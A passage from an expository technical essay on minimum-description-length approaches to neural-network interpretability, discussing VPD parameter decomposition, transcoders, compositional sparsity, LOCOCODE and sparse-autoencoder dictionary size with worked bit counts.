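| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output under random masks | 0.5 |
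| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the most damaging masks found | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | Causal importance, added up over all subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Importance of the same subcomponent at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Delta | Squared size of the leftover Δ | 10,000,000 |

The weights differ so much because the losses have very different scales. The two minimality losses are proxies for parts of a bit count, but none of the five losses is itself a count of bits.

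### One component for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues use a plainly wrong decomposition to explain why so many masks are needed. It has one component for each training input, with weights that give the right output on that input and an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component equals the original weights minus all the others and has importance 0 on every input. The components add up to the original network, and on each training input only one is active and the output is right. But they amount to a lookup table of the training data, and they can be constructed without looking inside the network.

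This table uses only one component at a time, like the SAE dictionary with an entry for every activation vector, and identifying one component out of a million takes only about 20 bits. Including the description length of all million components would reveal the problem, but VPD instead excludes the table by requiring the output to stay the same under every combination of masks.

For example, a network might have a single weight that multiplies its input by 2, and training data containing three inputs. The lookup table has three components equal to 2, one for each input, and a fourth equal to −4, so they sum to 2. On each input, the output is right when only that input's component is on, and also when all four are on. But if that component and one of the other components equal to 2 are on, the network multiplies by 4. Because the components treated as unimportant affect the output, VPD would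 have to mark them as important, which the importance loss penalises. A single component equal to 2 passes the test under every mask.

Braun and colleagues had already described a similar case in 2025, whose components were unrelated expert networks for different tasks. This case shows that requiring components to add up to the original weights does not by itself prevent splitting, since a leftover component can always correct the total. Braun and colleagues defined components as inactive if they could be removed partly or wholly in any combination, but APD relied on attributions instead of testing this directly.

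A second benefit of the test is that explanations of single inputs can be combined. If one set of components is enough for input A and another is enough for input B, the two sets together should give the right output on both, because the extra components on each input can be on or off without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain whole behaviours this way, such as closing brackets, and eventually the whole model.

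To check for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every entry they had. The researchers also looked for subcomponents in the smallest version that had several close matches in the largest, a sign of splitting. Only 2.7 percent did, compared with 57 percent for a transcoder. This second result is weaker evidence, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match at all. VPD doesn't reliably find the same subcomponents when it is rerun from different random starting points. The write directions had an average best cosine similarity of 0.48 between runs, below the 0.5 the researchers had required for a match, whereas transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 for the corresponding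 directions.

### Frequency and precision

A rank-one subcomponent can still serve two unrelated functions. If two circuits write to the same direction, their sum is also a rank-one matrix. When the circuits are never needed together, the combined subcomponent is important as often as the two separate ones are in total, so the importance loss does not favor separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent had one function when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

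They therefore added the frequency loss. A subcomponent that is important at s positions in a batch adds roughly s × log2(1 + s) to the loss. One subcomponent important at 1,000 positions adds 9,967, while two important at 500 each add 8,969 in total, so training favours splitting the one into two.

The justification in terms of description length concerns rounding. Storing each parameter of a subcomponent with b bits leaves an error δ proportional to 2^−b. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that this error does no harm where the subcomponent is unimportant, and that elsewhere it raises the KL divergence by an amount proportional to δ^n, where n is a whole number. The total harm is then proportional to s × 2^−nb, and keeping it below a fixed limit requires

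b > (1/n) × log2 s + a constant.

A subcomponent that the model uses more often must therefore be stored more precisely. Near a perfect match, the divergence normally grows with the square of the error, so n is 2 and the precision of each parameter grows by ½ log2 s bits. This is Grünwald's rule for the precision of a model's parameters, with the number of uses in place of the number of data points. Using a subcomponent 16 times as often adds two bits to each of its parameters. Counting those bits again at every use gives a total that grows as s × log2 s, which is the form of the frequency loss.

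The cost of naming a subcomponent changes in the opposite direction. Naming one that is important at a fraction f of positions takes −log2 f bits, which is more for rarer subcomponents. Suppose that doubling a subcomponent's frequency adds c bits to the cost of sending its parameters. The part of the combined cost per position that depends on frequency in this way is then

(c − 1) × f × log2 f.

Splitting a subcomponent into two rarer ones shortens the description if c is greater than 1 and lengthens it if c is less than 1. For a rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix, c is about 1,920 bits, or half a bit for each of the piece's 3,840 numbers. Splitting the piece in two then saves about 1,920 bits at every use and adds one bit for the longer name.

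But this conclusion depends on sending the parameters again at every use. If the receiver keeps the dictionary, the sender transmits each subcomponent only once, and splitting makes the message longer. Each use takes an extra bit for the name, and the dictionary has to hold two sets of 3,840 numbers instead of one, with each number needing only half a bit less precision. Specialised parts therefore give a shorter message than shared parts when the receiver sees one input in isolation, but not when the receiver sees all the inputs.

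VPD's training objective does not exactly match either calculation. Its importance loss acts as a fixed penalty for each important subcomponent, however often it is important, so nothing in training offsets the frequency loss. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula mainly because it worked in practice, and that the information-theoretic argument only partly motivated it. The frequency loss does not break up every common subcomponent. In the second layer of their model, for example, two subcomponents that help each token attend to the previous one are important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions.

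### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, perhaps in different layers, so Bushnaq and colleagues also provide a way to group them by description length. A group counts as active wherever any of its members is important. If there are k groups, and group i is active at s_i positions and has total rank r_i, the cost is

L = Σ s_i × (log2 k + α × r_i).

This is the same formula as APD's, but the two terms now have a different purpose. The log2 k term is for a receiver who already has the dictionary and gets descriptions of a whole data set, so needs only the names of the active groups. The rank term is for a receiver who studies one input in isolation and needs the matrices themselves. This answers the objection to APD, because the second receiver has a use for every rank-one piece. It also means that α now expresses how much the researcher cares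 about each kind of receiver, and is no longer a number of bits that the sender and receiver can work out.

The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing one of the pairs that lower the cost most. It continues until everything is in one group, then goes back to the point where merging stopped saving bits. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, merging lowers the cost if

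α < q/(1 − q) × ½ log2 k,

where q is the probability that one is important given that the other is.

With 9,972 groups and α = 1, two subcomponents merge if q is above 13 percent. The threshold rises to 60 percent at α = 10 and 94 percent at α = 100. If α were the actual number of bits needed to send a rank-one piece, with 3,840 numbers at 8 bits each, the threshold would be 99.98 percent and almost nothing would merge. α therefore largely determines how big the components are.

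Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because they already found most individual subcomponents understandable. The method misses some mechanisms because it counts subcomponents as occurring together only if they are important at the same position in the text. Attention, which moves information between tokens in a language model, often depends on one subcomponent at one position and another at a different position.

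### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They left out the parameters that convert tokens to activations and back, and divided the remaining 24 matrices, with about 28 million weights, into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 percent of those alive, had an importance above zero at each position in the text.

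A set of 205 subcomponents contains between about 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. This is roughly 1 to 3 percent of the number of weights decomposed, and it is the strongest evidence for the view that an input needs only a small part of the network. The whole dictionary of 9,972 live subcomponents contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights it replaces, so it does not compress the network.

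Naming 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits. This figure is not comparable to the 1,405 bits that Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula gives for one layer of GPT-2, although the two are close. VPD's message covers all four layers, identifies matrices instead of directions and contains no values, and the receiver also needs the text to run the selected weights on it.

The short description is also lossy. The original model's average loss in predicting text is 2.71, and it is 2.72 with every subcomponent fully on. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raises it to 2.94. If the others were unnecessary, turning them off would make no difference. The increase of 0.23 over the original is about a third of a bit per token. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12 percent of its training.

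### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLPs, the parts made up of ordinary neurons, and measuring how much the prediction loss increased. They tested transcoders that write to a single layer and transcoders that write to several. Because subcomponents and transcoder features differ in kind, they measured sparsity by the number of active parts per weight matrix or transcoder, the number of active parts per MLP, and the number of active parameters. On all three measures, VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at a given sparsity.

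This comparison favours VPD, however, because VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's clear advantage disappeared, and the best transcoders did better than VPD in some tests. A transcoder with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

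The retrained transcoders did well only under the conditions of their training. Some were trained with every transcoder receiving the original model's activations. When each received activations containing the errors of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors failed when they were given the original model's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. VPD's loss rose by only 0.32 to 0.42 in all the tests. Part of this stability comes from its training, in which random masks on random sets of matrices produce many patterns of error. The results suggest that VPD's description corresponds more closely to the original computation, but they do not show that it is shorter at equal accuracy.

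### How well the ablation test holds

The case for VPD over a lookup table rests on the claim that unimportant subcomponents can be on or off in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by searching for harmful masks with more steps of optimisation than they had used in training:

| Steps of optimisation | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
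| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, changing only subcomponents that VPD had marked as wholly or partly unimportant made the model far worse than this uniform guess. The claim therefore fails under a strong search for counterexamples, although it holds under a weak one.

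Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but they do not think it should withstand every possible mask. In a network with superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise to the computation, and the noise mostly cancels out. An unrestricted search over masks could turn off every idle circuit whose noise is negative and keep every one whose noise is positive, which would ruin the output even if the decomposition were correct. To make this harder, they made the search use the same masks for all 128 sequences in a batch, so that it would have to find faults that affect many inputs instead of exploiting the noise on one.

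They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the changes that someone studying or editing the model might realistically make. On this view, the idle circuits do play a small part in the computation, and leaving them out makes the description much shorter but causes rare failures. This is a choice of tolerance, like the ε that determines which SAE has the shortest description, but it covers altered versions of the network as well as the original. Even if a decomposition met the standard, the receiver would learn from it only which weights the model used, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as a proxy for a short description of the computation itself.

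## The view that units and connections should be counted together

Bushnaq and colleagues end their paper on VPD, which describes the parameters used on each input, by asking whether parameters are the right thing to describe. They want to understand the operations that turn an input into hidden activations and then into an output. A more direct target would be a short description of the computational graph of a forward pass (one run of the network on one input), including its units and the functions that connect them.

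A short description of the parameters need not be a short description of the computation, because parameters interact. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, 205 subcomponents matter on an average token, and they form 20,910 pairs. Someone given a list of these subcomponents would still have to work out which pairs meet at the same neuron and what happens there, for example whether one subcomponent has an effect only when another is present. The researchers took a first look at such interactions, which seemed simpler than in the worst case. This is encouraging but far from conclusive. VPD uses low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins for a subcomponent's simplicity, but its developers have no reason to think these are the best choices and know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

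### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

To trace how subcomponents work together, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs. Each node is a subcomponent, and each edge has a number for how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input. They estimated this influence from gradients, which measure how much the later node would change if the earlier one changed slightly. Such a graph shows how information flows, but the graph alone is not enough to compute the model's output, because an edge records the size of an effect and not the function that produced it.

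For example, suppose one part of a network computes max(0, a + b − 1) and another computes max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½). When a and b are both 1, both parts output 1, and both respond equally to a small change in a or b. Their attribution graphs for this input are identical. But when a is 1 and b is 0, the first part outputs 0 and the second outputs ½. Someone who saw only the attribution graph could not predict this difference.

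Gradients can also be poor estimates of the influence itself. If an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes upstream barely affect it, so the gradient is close to zero even though removing the upstream node might change the output a lot.

A description of a computation has to give the receiver enough information to run it. An attribution graph can be very short simply because it leaves out most of the computation, so comparing its length with a computational graph's would be misleading.

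### The cost of components, wiring and interpretation

Gauderis and colleagues propose a way to count the bits in such a description. They state it in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, but the main idea needs little of that. They treat a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box is a component, such as a weight matrix. The total cost has two parts:

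representation cost = bits for the wiring + bits for each component

total cost = representation cost + interpretation cost

The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how to translate what the components do into terms a person understands. It depends on the person, whereas the representation cost depends only on the diagram and the code.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total cost is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. The bound follows from two steps. First, a receiver who has the interpretation method and the function the network computes can produce the explanation by applying the method to the function, so describing the explanation takes no more bits than describing those two. Second, a receiver who has all the components and the wiring can assemble the function, so describing the function takes no more bits than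 describing the components and wiring.

The bound is useful because researchers can calculate the description length of the representation, but lowering it does not necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. If someone rewrites the diagram without changing the network's function or the interpretation method, the explanation of the whole network and the shortest description of that explanation stay the same. Only the component-by-component description becomes shorter, which may still help a person who has to learn the explanation one component at a time.

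The definition also gives a rule for when rewriting is worthwhile, which Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion. A rewriting that shortens the representation is worthwhile if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the interpretation, so that the total falls or stays the same. For example, a rewriting that saves 80 bits of representation can add at most 80 bits to the interpretation of the components. The criterion is hard to apply because nobody has measured in bits how difficult components are to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to components people are likely to find easier to understand, which assumes that what compresses is understandable.

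They also want the explanation to reproduce each component to within a tolerance ε, and argue that it will then reproduce the behaviour of the whole network. This is true if it reproduces the components exactly, but small errors can grow. If each of ten components in a row doubles the error it receives and adds an error of ε, the final error is 1,023ε. The whole network therefore still needs to be tested, even if every component is within tolerance.

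### Three versions of a small classifier

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate the representation cost with a linear classifier that has 64 input features and four outputs, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. The undivided version is a single matrix from all the inputs to all the outputs. In the entangled version, a bottleneck reduces 32 of the features to four numbers, which both the animal part and the colour part use. The separated version removes the connection from the bottleneck to the colour part, which then uses only the other 32 features.

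| Version | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Entangled | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separated | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The separated version is shorter than the entangled one however many bits a box or wire takes, because it has fewer of them and fewer weights. Whether it is also shorter than the undivided version depends on that number. If each box or wire takes c bits, the undivided version takes 3c + 2,048 bits and the separated one takes 9c + 1,600, so the undivided version is the shortest of the three once c exceeds about 75. Gauderis and colleagues remark that the constants matter less than which version is shorter, but here which version is shorter depends on a constant. Still, 75 bits is a lot for a wire, since naming both of its ends takes only about 27 bits even among 10,000 nodes. The undivided version would be the shortest only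 if c also included something like the effort of learning about another part.

The example also does not reach the shortest description. Because the classifier is linear, the bottleneck and the animal part can be multiplied together into one matrix with 64 weights. This leaves 7 boxes and wires and 128 weights, which take 1,136 bits in total. The four boxes and wires that the undivided version lacks add 64 bits, but from them the receiver can infer that half of the 256 weights are zero, which saves 1,024 bits. This version is shorter than the undivided one as long as c is below 256.

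But the shortest description also removes the bottleneck, so if the network really computes those four numbers along the way, the description gets the right outputs by different steps. Gauderis and colleagues strictly define a rewriting as one that replaces each component with an equivalent piece of the new diagram, which would rule out merging the bottleneck with the animal part. In practice they compare only the outputs of the whole diagram, which would allow the merge. The choice between these standards matters more here than the choice of c, because it changes the length by 608 bits and determines whether the explanation includes an internal step.

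### Does a small wiring diagram exist?

Dividing a network into simpler components usually makes the diagram larger. Gauderis and colleagues expect it to stay a manageable size because of a property called compositional sparsity. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines a function of d variables as compositionally sparse if it can be built from functions that each depend on only a few variables, and if the number of these functions grows no faster than some fixed power of d. For example, the sum of 1,000 numbers can be computed with 999 additions of two numbers each.

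Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof translates the computer's steps into a circuit of logic gates with a few inputs each. They combine this with an earlier result that approximating a compositionally sparse function of d variables to within ε can require on the order of ε^−d parameters in a network with one hidden layer, but only about dε^−2 in a deep network that follows the function's structure. With 10 variables and an error of 0.1, that is 10 billion parameters compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

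This is a weak guarantee for interpretability. A number that grows as a fixed power of d can still be enormous. For example, the cube of 768, the width of GPT-2's layers, is about 453 million. A trained network is already a compositionally sparse description of its own function, because it consists of additions and multiplications of two numbers and simple functions of one number. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a description smaller than the network researchers are trying to explain. It doesn't guarantee meaningful parts either, since a logic gate on its own means little to a person.

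Even if a function has a small and meaningful decomposition, a network trained on it may compute it some other way. Danhofer and colleagues distinguish between what networks can represent and what they can learn. They cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that, if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of polynomial size from examples. Many kinds of structured functions are easier to learn. But Danhofer and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent finds sparse components without help, and which decomposition a network learns when several are possible.

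There is some encouraging evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented Texas and then produced Austin. This shows that a network can use an intermediate step that a person would recognise. However, the attribution graph behind this evidence covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show that the model's whole computation has few connections.

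Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment in open-ended evolution, and they trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the picture. Each hidden neuron has a value for every pixel, so they could display those values as an image and see how the network built up the picture. The evolved network was close to a modular design, in which each part had its own function and was reused where needed. The trained network split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated concepts.

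Researchers who selected the shortest description that gave the right outputs might choose the evolved network's design to explain both networks, and that explanation would be wrong about the trained one. Kumar and colleagues do not conclude that gradient descent always has this effect, and a network that draws one picture is very different from a language model. But this case is enough to show that a trained network may not compute a function in a neat way even when one exists.

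### Earlier counts of nodes and edges

Other researchers had already counted the bits for units and connections together, mostly to choose a model for some data rather than to explain an existing network. *Applying MDL to Learning Best Model Granularity* gives a formula for a network with k nodes. In addition to the bits for the biases and weights, it includes k(k − 1) bits to record whether each node connects to each other node. For 100 nodes that is 9,900 bits, however many connections the network has, so removing a connection eliminates the bits for its weight but doesn't reduce the bits for the wiring. The experiment used networks with a fixed wiring pattern, so the wiring did not affect the choice. The total was shortest with seven hidden nodes.

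Bayesian networks, which show how variables depend on each other, have a more complete count. *An Efficient Search Strategy for Aggregation and Discretization of Attributes* (2014) describes Friedman and Goldszmidt's version, which adds up the bits needed to describe the graph, its parameters and the data. An extra edge adds bits for the graph and parameters, but it can save bits on the data by making one variable more predictable from another. The data include every variable's value, so whatever the network cannot predict must also be encoded. In an ordinary neural network, however, the earlier units determine the values of the later ones exactly.

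*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) uses a count of this kind to design whole networks. The sender states the number of units and then, for each unit, its activation function, its bias and its outgoing connections. Each connection has a target, a type and a weight written as a fraction. Simpler fractions take fewer bits under this code. For example, 2/5 takes 12 bits and 103/250 takes 33. More complicated activation functions take more bits, from 0 for a linear unit to 8 for a step function. The message ends with the training data, encoded using the network's predictions.

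Gradient descent cannot add or remove units, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that evolved 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations. One task was to predict the next letter in strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 100 strings, the chosen network correctly predicted every predictable letter in the test. It was small enough for the researchers to understand, and they proved that it would be correct for strings of any length.

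The method did less well when it had too little data for the task. When four letters each had to occur equally often, it reached 68.6 percent accuracy with 100 training strings, compared with 99.8 percent for the best ordinary recurrent network. With 500 strings, its accuracy rose to 99.9 percent. This is a typical weakness of a two-part code, since on a small data set the correct network may save fewer bits than it takes to describe the network itself.

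A count of connections would also need to include the bits in their weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a single weight with enough digits could encode an entire body of text, so a graph with one connection could be very sparse and still have a very long description. Lan and colleagues' code prevents this by counting every digit. It does not count how many units are active on each input, because the receiver computes the activations by running the network.

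### Adding sparse activations to the count

To see the effect of counting active units and connections together, suppose a researcher can describe two successive layers of a network in either of two bases, or choices of units. Basis A has fewer active units, and Basis B has far fewer connections. Both reproduce the layers equally well. Each active unit's value takes 7 bits, and each connection's weight takes 8.

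| | Basis A | Basis B |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Active units per token | 20 | 25 |
| Possible connections | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Connections present | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Bits for activations, per token | 339 | 449 |
| Bits for connections, sent once | 8,000,000 | 342,000 |

The activations take L0 × (7 + log2 D) bits, where D is the number of units in a layer, as in the formula for SAEs. Basis A needs no bits to specify which connections are present, because all of them are. Basis B needs about 182,000 bits to identify its 20,000 connections and 160,000 bits for their weights.

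The sender transmits only the activations of the first layer. The receiver can compute the second layer's activations from these, using the connections and an agreed activation function, so the sender doesn't have to send the second message that separate SAEs would require.

Basis B's description starts almost 7.7 million bits shorter than Basis A's but grows by about 110 more bits per token, so it is shorter only up to about 69,700 tokens. After 10,000 tokens, Basis A has taken 11.4 million bits and Basis B 4.8 million. After a million tokens, Basis A has taken 347 million and Basis B 449 million. Identifying the active units as an unordered set would move the crossover to about 87,700 tokens.

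With enough data, the activations therefore take far more bits to describe than the connections. Even if Basis B's connections took no bits, Basis A would have the shorter description after about 72,800 tokens. For a billion tokens, a small number in language-model training, the connections account for less than 0.003 percent of Basis A's total.

The example leaves out the direction vectors that translate each unit into the network's own activations. If each vector has 768 entries of 8 bits, the extra 1,000 units in Basis B add 6.1 million bits per layer. Over two layers they add 12.3 million bits, more than Basis B saves on connections, so Basis A would give the shorter description from the first token. Basis B's early advantage therefore depends on assuming the receiver already has the direction vectors.

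### Which inputs count

One reply is that a person trying to understand a network studies the graph once and then follows it on a small number of inputs, not on a billion tokens. For someone who looks at 100 passages of 100 tokens each, Basis B takes less than half as many bits as Basis A, again leaving out the directions. On this view, the researcher should count the inputs a person will examine, not the ones the network was trained on.

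Counting units and connections together is reasonable if the description is meant for a person, but the count alone can't determine which basis is best, because the answer depends on the number of tokens described. With N tokens, saving one bit per token on activations shortens the description as much as saving N bits on connections. Choosing N therefore amounts to choosing how much sparse activations matter relative to sparse connections, and nothing in the network determines N. Two researchers could use the same code and agree on every bit count, yet prefer different bases because one plans to study more text.

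The answer also depends on where the description begins. If the graph covered the whole network, the sender would transmit only the tokens. These take the same number of bits in both bases, so the total lengths would differ only in the bits used to describe the connections, however many tokens there were. Sparse activations save bits in the two-layer example only because the graph starts in the middle of the network.

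A person following one forward pass needs only the active units and the connections between them. In Basis A, 20 active units in each layer have 400 connections between them, whose weights take 3,200 bits. Naming the active units in both layers and giving the first layer's values brings the total to about 3,740 bits. In Basis B, each unit in the second layer receives 10 connections on average, so 25 typical active units receive at most 250 from active units in the first layer. The weights take up to 2,000 bits, and recording which of the 625 pairs are connected takes up to 625 more. Describing the active units in the same way brings the total to at most about 3,350 bits.

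Basis B thus gives a shorter description of a single forward pass, even though it has more active units. If the sender repeated the relevant connections for every token, basis B's description would remain shorter for any amount of text. Repeating the connections resembles VPD's case of a receiver who studies one input in isolation. It is also the closest of these counts to the description that Bushnaq and colleagues want, but it treats each forward pass as if the receiver had learned nothing from the previous ones.

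### Sparse codes from a penalty on weights

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1999), in *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE*, gave a different reply to Hinton and Zemel's argument that the weights can be left out because the sender transmits them only once. They doubted that the only purpose of a code for sensory data was efficient transmission over an ideal channel. A brain or a computer also has to build the mappings that produce and use the code, with limited hardware, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber treated the bits needed to describe those mappings as a scarce resource.

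LOCOCODE ("low-complexity coding and decoding") trains an autoencoder while keeping the description of its weights short. It searches for weights that can vary widely without much effect on the output, because these take fewer digits to describe. The training objective contains no term for sparse activations, but the resulting codes were usually sparse.

The argument for counting units and connections together is that activations determine how precise the weights must be. An error in a weight affects the next unit in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies, so it has no effect when the activation is zero. Halving a unit's activation saves one bit per outgoing weight at the same tolerance, or 100 bits for a unit with 100 outgoing connections. A penalty on description length therefore pushes activations towards zero, most strongly in units with many outgoing connections. VPD's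 frequency loss rests on similar reasoning.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested this on 5-by-5-pixel images made from ten possible horizontal and vertical bars. Each bar appeared with probability one fifth, so an image contained two on average. LOCOCODE started with 25 hidden units, removed 15, and kept one for each bar. An ordinary autoencoder kept all 25 and did not find the bars. At nearly the same reconstruction error, LOCOCODE's code used 1.22 bits per pixel, compared with 1.44 for independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals.

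The comparison was less clear on photographs. For an aerial view of a village, LOCOCODE used 0.69 bits per pixel and independent component analysis used 0.80, but LOCOCODE's error was about 5 percent larger. The bits per pixel include only the code, not the weights. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that training takes more computation as the number of outputs grows, which is a problem for autoencoders with large inputs.

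The experiments suggest that a network can have both sparse activations and weights that take few bits to describe, whereas in the example of Basis A and Basis B the researcher has to trade one for the other. But the penalty did not always produce sparse codes. In one test with eight equally likely patterns and five hidden units, LOCOCODE usually kept three units and represented each pattern by a different combination of active and inactive units, so on average half of the three were active. When the inputs contained zeros and there were eight hidden units, it mostly used a separate unit for each pattern. Weights leading from a zero input need little precision, so the extra units added few bits.

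The code for recordings of spoken vowels was not sparse either. A few feature detectors could not convey the inputs precisely enough, so the network kept additional units with continuous values to supply the missing information. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expected their method to work well on data in which a few simple causes explain each input, such as the bars, and to be less useful for mixtures of sounds, where many causes contribute to every measurement.

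## How dictionary size trades against the number of active units

A receiver needs the dictionary to decode an SAE's message, because the message refers to dictionary entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because the sender transmits it only once. This is reasonable for a single dictionary but less reliable for choosing among several, because dictionary size can grow with the number of inputs.

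Ayonrinde and colleagues count 1,999 bits for naming an entry in the lookup table because they give an entry to every possible sequence of 128 tokens. But a data set of a million tokens contains at most a million different activation vectors. Naming one of those takes 20 bits, and a 7-bit value brings the message to 27 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the SAE. The lookup table, which the criterion was meant to rule out, therefore has the shorter description if the bits for storing the dictionary are left out. Storing it takes 768 new numbers for every token. At 8 bits each, that is 6,144 bits, more than the 5,376 bits for the raw activations.

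Another way to exclude a table of memorised vectors is to measure the error on test data, where the table's error would usually exceed the tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend this for small data sets. However, it excludes only dictionaries that fail on new data. For a dictionary that works on new data but is ten times larger than necessary, the only penalty is the extra 3.3 bits needed to name each active entry.

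### Counting the code and the dictionary

Anthropic's interpretability team had proposed counting both parts more than a year earlier, in a short note in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). The team had no satisfactory definition of a feature and did not know how many features to look for. A dictionary that is too small misses some features, while one that is too large splits a single feature into several. The team suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", which would settle both questions.

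The factorisation is A = SD, where each row of A is one activation vector, D is the dictionary, and S is the sparse code, which gives the weight on each row of D. To measure the information in S and D, the researchers sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins. They then summed −log2 p over all the entries, where p is the share of the matrix's entries that fall in the same bin. If 95 percent of the entries in S are zero, for example, each zero takes 0.07 bits.

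A larger dictionary increases the number of bits needed for S as well as for D. If the dictionary doubles in size and the number of active entries stays the same, nonzero values become half as common in S, so each takes one more bit to encode.

The researchers tested the idea on synthetic data. They generated sparse vectors with a known number of factors and projected them at random into 32 dimensions. They then ran dictionary learning with various dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The best tradeoffs between error and information all came from dictionaries with as many entries as there were true factors. These dictionaries also matched the true factors most closely.

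It is unclear how much the bounce depends on counting D. With 100 bins, a number takes at most 6.6 bits, which happens when the bins are equally full, so a dictionary of 64 entries in 32 dimensions would take at most about 13,600 bits. That adds 13.6 bits per vector for 1,000 vectors, but only about 0.01 for a million. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a similar bounce on MNIST without counting the decoder, so the bits for the code alone can produce one. They also noticed that the description started to lengthen at about the dictionary size where more entries went completely unused, although they did not test this systematically.

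The researchers built sparse factors into the synthetic data. Anthropic wrote that finding such bounces in real models would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find, but did not report any in the note. In a companion note, the team wrote that sparse factorisations of real activations sometimes suggested simple hypotheses, but that nothing had yet persuaded them that these were the "fundamental truth" about a model. They asked readers to treat this work like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

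Signal processing had the same difficulty before interpretability did. Ramirez and Sapiro (2012) objected in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* that sparse models worked only if someone tuned critical parameters by hand for each data set. They used MDL to derive algorithms with no such parameters. A dictionary entry, like an extra degree in a polynomial, is worth including only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to send. Suppose an entry takes 6,144 bits to send and replaces two active entries with one each time it is used, which saves 21.6 bits in the GPT-2 example. It must then be used at least 285 times to be worth including. An average entry in that SAE is active on 0.26 percent of tokens, so 285 uses take about 110,000 tokens.

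### Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary

In the GPT-2 example, each active entry takes 7 + log2 25,000 = 21.6 bits. Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 entries raises this to 22.6 bits, so the message gets shorter only if the active count falls by more than 1/22.6, or about 4.4 percent, from 65 to about 62. Naming the active entries as an unordered set shortens the names, which makes the extra bits a larger share of the message, so the active count has to fall slightly further, to about 61.

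The larger the dictionary, the smaller the percentage drop in L0 needed for a doubling to shorten the code. With a million entries, each active entry takes 26.9 bits, and the drop needed is about 3.6 percent. If every further doubling lowered L0 by 5 percent, code length alone would never give a reason to stop. A best size exists only because the reductions in L0 eventually get smaller, as they must, since L0 can't keep falling once each input has only one active entry.

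If the description length includes the dictionary, a larger dictionary must save enough bits per token to make up for its own size. The SAE's dictionary has 25,000 entries of 768 numbers each, which take 153.6 million bits at 8 bits per number, and doubling it adds the same again. If doubling lowers L0 from 65 to 60, it saves 48 bits per token and makes up for the added bits after 3.2 million tokens. If L0 falls only to 62, it saves under 3 bits per token and needs 54 million tokens.

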